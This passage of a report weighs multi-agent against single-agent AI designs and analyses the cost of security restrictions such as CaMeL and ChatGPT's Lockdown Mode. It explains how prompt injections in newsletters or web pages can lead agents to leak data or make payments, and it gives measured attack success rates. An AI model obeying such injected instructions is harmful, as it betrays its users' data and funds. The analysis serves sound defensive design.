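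The third method gave the most consistent gains. Overall, distillation improved the single agent by an average of 4.8%, but it still performed slightly worse than the full team. Average gains were 4% to 6% on familiar kinds of problems and 1% to 3% on unfamiliar ones. The student models were smaller than the models that debated, so some of the improvement may come from learning from a larger model rather than from the debate. The experiments also tested only reasoning, without tools.

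A single agent doesn't always benefit from following a multi-agent team's procedure. In *From Multi-Agent to Single-Agent*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave a single agent the tools and knowledge of a data-analysis team, and tested it with and without the team's fixed sequence of steps. On the same cause-and-effect problems, the sequence raised the agent's normalized score for choosing the right statistical method by 19.6 points, but lowered its normalized score for the accuracy of the final number by 10.3 points. Different approaches could produce a good number, and the fixed sequence ruled some of them out.

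One way to predict whether a team's sequence will help is to run an agent several times and check whether runs that differ more in approach also differ more in score. If they do, the approach matters and the sequence is more likely to help. Across 16 comparisons, the benefit of keeping the sequence fell as this relationship weakened (r = −0.80).

Distillation can preserve a team's skill while removing the boundaries that a safety design relied on. If a developer distilled the email assistant's reader and payer into one model, both roles would share one context, which would include the malicious newsletter. Ordinary code would also have no message between components to check. Limits outside the model, such as the list of approved accounts, would still work.

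Removing the boundaries between agents has one safety benefit, because they can no longer pass errors or hostile instructions to each other. For a developer interested only in performance, though, distilling a team into a single agent makes it easier to get the team's advantages without keeping the team. The main advantage a distilled agent can't copy is the time saved by parallel work.

### Longer contexts and better handoffs

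Better use of long contexts would also favor the single agent. In Anchan and Sen's crossover formula, splitting a task helps only when the task is long enough for the loss from a full context to exceed the loss from handoffs. The next table applies the formula to their ledger example and shows how the result would change if either loss were ten times smaller. In the last column, the designer can place one handoff wherever it helps most.

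| Change | Splitting pays if agents hand over after every transaction | Splitting pays with one well-placed handoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | From 22 transactions | From 8 |
| Long-context loss ten times smaller | From 202 | From 21 |
| Handoff loss ten times smaller | From 4 | From 3 |
| Both ten times smaller | From 22 | From 8 |

If better models reduce both losses at the same rate, the crossover stays in the same place, though the difference between the two designs shrinks. Otherwise, the direction it moves depends on which loss falls faster.

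Some evidence suggests that handoffs are improving. In one of Gao and colleagues' math debates, a solver found the correct answer, 55, but the summary for the next round recorded only that the solvers disagreed, and the same solver then switched to 28. Passing on such summaries instead of the full text gave worse results with weaker models but made little difference with Gemini 2.0 Flash. In *AppSci-Bench*, the strongest models never lost the field name that weaker models left out of their briefings.

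Kimi K2.5 still had trouble with long contexts. Its single agent gained 14.3 points on BrowseComp when the software discarded old material. Part of that gain may come from no longer reaching the 256,000-token limit. A larger limit would solve that problem, but the model might still use long contexts badly.

Neither kind of progress guarantees that a security boundary will have little effect on performance, because even a much better reader can't pass on a detail that the rules keep out of its message.

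## When is the cost too high for developers to accept?

Developers already accept tight restrictions on their agents, but rarely for security. Most agents in commercial use in 2025 took only a few steps before a person intervened, because their developers valued reliability more than autonomy. Whether a developer will also accept a restriction that makes the results worse depends mainly on how much harm it prevents and who would otherwise bear that harm.

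### How companies limit their agents

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. The main results cover only the 86 survey responses that described systems already in use or in a pilot.

In 68% of these systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. Research prototypes ran for much longer. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also fixed the order of the work in advance. For example, an agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatments always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It decides how to do each stage but can't add or reorder stages. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked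 in a sandbox where automated tests checked its changes.

Reliability was the main reason for these limits. 38% of practitioners chose technical performance, which includes reliability, as their biggest challenge, while 17% chose compliance and 3% governance. The interviewed teams said they currently put quality and correctness ahead of security, even though 69% of the surveyed systems retrieve confidential data. Much of their security came from design choices that also limited the damage from ordinary mistakes. One agent could write bug reports but not change the live system, and another had only the permissions of the employee it was helping.

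The limits were acceptable partly because the agents replaced slow manual work. Teams reported that an agent taking several minutes was still about ten times as fast as a person, and 66% of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond. The interviewed teams also considered the cost of running the models negligible next to the pay of the doctors and engineers whose time they saved. For developers like these, a security design that doubles token use or adds a minute of delay should be easy to accept. A design that completes fewer tasks is harder to accept, because an expensive employee has to do the remaining tasks.

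The survey has important gaps. Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their own professional networks, and the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. The main results also leave out agents that never reached users, so they can't show that simple designs succeed more often than ambitious ones. The teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and companies may have loosened their step limits since then because agents can now work for much longer without help.

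### One writer and several readers

Companies that build coding agents have argued publicly about how far to divide work among agents. Cognition, which makes Devin, took the strongest position against multi-agent systems in June 2025, when its co-founder Walden Yan published the post "Don't Build Multi-Agents". According to the guide *Cognition / Devin*, Yan argued that agents need the full record of earlier work because a subagent that receives only a short message can misunderstand its task.

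In an interview for jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan gave the example of an orchestrator that divides the work of copying the game Flappy Bird. One subagent might build a background that looks like a Mario game, while another draws a bird from a different game. Sharing the full history would help, but subagents working at the same time still couldn't see each other's decisions, such as which visual style to use. Yan preferred to have agents work one after another, each with the full history. That history eventually gets too long, so Cognition trained a separate model to pick out the details worth keeping.

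The day after Yan's post, Anthropic published its account of its multi-agent research system. The two companies were describing different work, which explains why they seemed to disagree. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* points out that reading is easier to divide than writing. A third agent can compare conflicting conclusions from two agents that read different sources, but if two agents write conflicting code, someone has to make it work together. In Anthropic's system, the subagents mostly read, and the final report isn't split among them. Yan also noted that the coding tools Claude Code and OpenCode restricted their subagents to reading.

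By April 2026, Yan had changed position. Cognition now holds that "a narrower class works, where agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded", meaning only one agent at a time changes the code. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes one of the company's designs, in which a separate agent reviews Devin's code without seeing the conversation that produced it. This reviewer finds an average of two bugs per set of proposed changes, about 58% of them severe. Devin then uses its knowledge of the user's instructions to decide which bugs to fix.

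In another design, a manager agent divides a large project among several copies of Devin. Cognition still rejects loosely organized swarms, in which agents negotiate with one another, as "mostly a distraction". It also tried having a small, cheap model call a stronger one for help, but the small model was too weak to identify when it needed help or to write useful queries. This worked better between two strong models, but using two strong models removes much of the saving.

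Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* moves toward the same middle ground from the other side. It recommends starting with a single agent and reports that some teams spent months building elaborate multi-agent systems, then found that a better prompt for one agent worked equally well. It recommends several agents when irrelevant material would fill up a single context, when parts of the task can run in parallel, or when one agent would have too many tools or conflicting instructions. An agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because its context already contains the reasons for each choice, but a separate agent can run them, since that requires little background.

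Cognition sells a coding agent, LangChain sells tools for building agents, and Anthropic charges by the token, so each has a commercial interest in what it recommends. Anthropic's advice to start with one agent is somewhat more credible because the company would earn more from teams of agents, which it estimates use three to ten times as many tokens. The evidence for Cognition's reviewer is weaker because ZenML gives no false-alarm rate and no comparison with Devin reviewing its own work. The false-alarm rate matters because reviewers in controlled tests sometimes rejected many correct answers.

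If the two companies' current advice is right and helpers work better when they only read, a developer loses little by denying them permission to write. But the main agent still reads what the helpers send back and can act, so a malicious instruction in a web page could reach it through a helper's summary. Preventing that requires a boundary between reading and acting, which neither company recommends on performance grounds.

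### A restriction that users can switch on

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode restricts ChatGPT for security, and OpenAI acknowledges that this makes the product less useful. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the setting as one for users with higher security needs, or for times when they are willing to give up some functions for stricter protection. OpenAI first offered it to enterprise customers in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. It is optional for these users and off by default.

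Lockdown Mode is meant to stop a prompt injection from sending private data to an attacker. Simon Willison calls the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. Lockdown Mode mostly removes the third. In this mode, ChatGPT can't browse live web pages, so it can't leak a customer's address by requesting a URL that contains it.

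According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, turning on the setting of that name stops ChatGPT from doing deep research (searching many sources for a report), using agent mode (carrying out tasks online) and downloading files for data analysis. Users can still upload files, and ChatGPT keeps its memory of earlier conversations. The setting doesn't change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so a company still has to secure Codex separately.

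Lockdown Mode takes a different approach from CaMeL. It still lets the model read hostile text, so an instruction in an uploaded file could make an answer wrong, but it limits what the attacker can gain. Willison (2026) wrote that it "looks really good to me". OpenAI doesn't promise complete protection. In a statement quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, it warns that data could still escape through connected apps or "unforeseen combinations of capabilities". It also says the mode is "not intended for everyone".

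OpenAI evidently expects some customers to accept a large loss of function and most to refuse it. A law firm that uses ChatGPT to review confidential contracts may not need live browsing, but someone planning a trip would lose much of their reason to use ChatGPT without it. An optional mode lets each of them choose, but many users don't know how often they encounter attacks or how likely those attacks are to succeed.

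### A break-even rule

A developer should add a restriction when the harm it prevents per task is greater than the value it loses per task. Suppose an agent encounters an attack in a share q of its tasks. The restriction lowers the attacks' success rate from a to a′ and the share of legitimate tasks completed from u to u′. If a completed task is worth V and a successful attack costs H, the restriction is worthwhile when

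q × (a − a′) × H > (u − u′) × V.

Any extra spending on tokens or engineering belongs on the right-hand side.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured both success rates on MultiAgentDojo, so the rule can be applied to their results for CaMeL with secured messages. The other values are assumptions. One task in 1,000 contains an attack, and each completed task saves the firm £5 of staff time. In the low-stakes use, the assistant sorts mail and drafts replies for a person to send, and a successful attack wastes £100 of staff time. In the high-stakes use, it pays invoices, and a successful attack empties a £50,000 account.

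| Model | Value lost per task | Harm avoided, low stakes | Harm avoided, high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | £2.69 | £0.04 | £18.05 |
| Claude Fable 5 | £0.83 | less than £0.01 | £0.75 |
| GPT-5.5 | £1.03 | £0 | £0 |

For GPT-4.1 in the high-stakes use, for example, the harm avoided is 0.001 × 0.361 × £50,000 = £18.05. The share of completed tasks falls by 53.7 points, so the value lost is 0.537 × £5 = £2.69.

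CaMeL isn't worth its cost in the low-stakes use with any of these models. With GPT-4.1, it is worth its cost when a successful attack would cost more than about £7,400, so the firm should use it for payments but not for sorting mail.

For Fable 5, the costs and benefits of CaMeL are too close to say whether it is worthwhile. The measured attack rate is 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9% to 2.5%, so the harm avoided could be between £0.45 and £1.25 per task. On the benchmark tasks that Fable 5 didn't refuse, CaMeL would lose only about £0.33 of value per task, so it would be worthwhile if the attack rate were the same.

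No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, so the table shows no benefit from restricting it. In the high-stakes use, CaMeL would be worth using if more than about 2.1% of real attacks succeeded. An attacker who knew that a firm paid invoices automatically might design an attack for that firm's assistant and try it repeatedly, which would raise both the success rate and the share of tasks with an attack.

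The rule also has to account for alternatives to the restriction, such as upgrading the model. Under these assumptions, a restricted GPT-4.1 produces £1.24 of value per payment task. An unrestricted GPT-5.5 produces £4.33 before any losses from attacks, and would still produce more after those losses unless attacks succeeded more than about 6% of the time. For a firm with the older model, upgrading is probably a better first step than adding CaMeL.

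A limit on payments may be better still. If ordinary code capped the assistant's spending at £500 a day and the firm checked its account daily, a successful attack would cost at most £500 before someone noticed. The expected harm with GPT-4.1 would fall from £18.05 per task to £0.18, and CaMeL would no longer be worth £2.69. The limit would cost only about £0.10 per task even if it sent one legitimate payment in 50 to a person for approval. But a spending limit can't contain every kind of harm, because no similar limit would undo the leak of a confidential contract.

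The calculation treats a rare loss of £50,000 as equivalent to many small losses with the same total. A small firm might go bankrupt after losing £50,000, so it could reasonably accept a restriction that, on average, loses slightly more value than it saves. A large company with insurance has less reason to do so.

### When someone else pays for the harm

The company that chooses an agent's architecture often doesn't bear the full cost of an attack. Suppose a software company sells the GPT-4.1 payment assistant to small firms. If the assistant completes fewer tasks, the company loses the full £2.69 through lower prices and lost sales. But if an attacker empties a customer's account, the company pays only a tenth of the loss. Restricting the assistant would then save the company £1.81 per task in attack losses, which is less than the £2.69 it would give up. The company would therefore leave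 the restriction out, even though its customers would lose far more from attacks than they gained from the extra completed tasks.

Liability changes this calculation by making the company responsible for more of the loss. In the example, the restriction becomes worthwhile for the company once it has to pay about 15% of the harm. For GPT-5.5, liability would make no difference on the benchmark's figures, because they imply zero expected harm. A court or an insurer would therefore need a realistic estimate of attack rates for liability to encourage the right precautions.

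Customers can have the same effect if they refuse to buy an unrestricted product. Restricting it then loses the developer much less value, because the alternative is no sale. This may be one reason why Lockdown Mode was first available on enterprise plans, whose customers often have their own security staff and confidential data to protect. Customers who can't judge a product's security are less likely to demand it.

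Rules can also leave developers without a choice. In the interviews by Pan and colleagues, some companies banned certain outside software libraries, and some regulations prevented teams from sending sensitive data to an outside model provider. In five of the 20 cases, connecting an agent to older systems with existing security and compliance requirements limited what the agent could do or where the company could use it. These teams still deployed their agents, which suggests that developers will accept substantial restrictions when the alternative is not deploying.

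### Does competition favor unrestricted agents?

A developer may reject an otherwise acceptable restriction if competitors don't use it. The writer Gwern Branwen made a general version of this argument in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only gives answers or predictions for a person to act on, while an agent acts by itself. Branwen argued that companies that let agents act will outcompete companies that don't, because agents don't have to wait for a person. Branwen also argued that agents can become more intelligent, because a system that chooses what to read, calculate or test next learns more than one that passively receives data.

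Drexler takes the opposite view, that a full set of narrow services leaves little for a general agent to add. These services could develop new ones, while people choose the goals and approve important actions.

The agents in the 2025 survey look more like Drexler's services than like Branwen's agents, because they had narrow tasks, a fixed order of work and people who checked the results. But the survey shows what developers chose at one time, and Branwen's argument is about how their choices change under competition. One source of pressure is the time people spend approving work. If an agent works for an hour and a person needs five minutes to approve the result, approval takes up 8% of the total time. If a better agent does the same work in one minute, that share rises to 83%. ZenML reports that some of Cognition's users have already become the bottleneck because they spend so much time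 managing agents and reviewing their work.

Which side is right also depends on the task. When people can specify the steps in advance, as with insurance approvals, a set of services can do as well as an agent and may be more reliable. But a system that has to follow a fixed plan completes fewer tasks when each step depends on what the last one revealed, as CaMeL's results show. Competition should therefore push developers hardest to loosen restrictions in open-ended work such as research and software development.

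Dung and Mai reach a similar conclusion about competition from their comparison of safety techniques. They judge how much each technique would cost a developer:

| Technique | How it works | Safety tax |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the better ones | Low |
| Learning from AI feedback | Another model gives the ratings, following written principles | Low |
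| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | Low |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and adjust internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | Low |
| Debate | Two models argue and a person picks the winner | Unclear |
| Scientist AI | A model explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | High |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides each task among weaker models | High |

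Developers give up little by training a model on human feedback, largely because it makes the model more useful as well as safer, so they would want it anyway. Step limits and read-only helpers are similar, since companies adopted them for reliability. Debate might become practical if another model could replace the human judge, or if a small amount of debate training turned out to be enough. Developers would give up a lot with Scientist AI, because a system trained this way would probably be much less capable than current models for the foreseeable future.

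None of these techniques restricts an agent's permissions, so the ratings apply to modular architectures only by analogy. Iterated amplification is the most similar to them, but its main expense is having a person divide the tasks, which an orchestrator avoids. The performance lost with a design like CaMeL also depends heavily on the model and the task. The loss could be small for a strong model that pays routine invoices and too large to accept for one that does research on unfamiliar websites.

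Dung and Mai expect private AI labs to reject techniques that greatly reduce performance, for fear of falling behind. They suggest that publicly funded projects, which don't face the same commercial pressure, could pursue these techniques instead. They also consider political action central to making developers more willing to accept the performance loss. A rule that applied to every company would address the fear of falling behind. If all payment assistants had to keep reading separate from acting, each company would still sell a less capable product, but none would lose customers to a rival without that separation.
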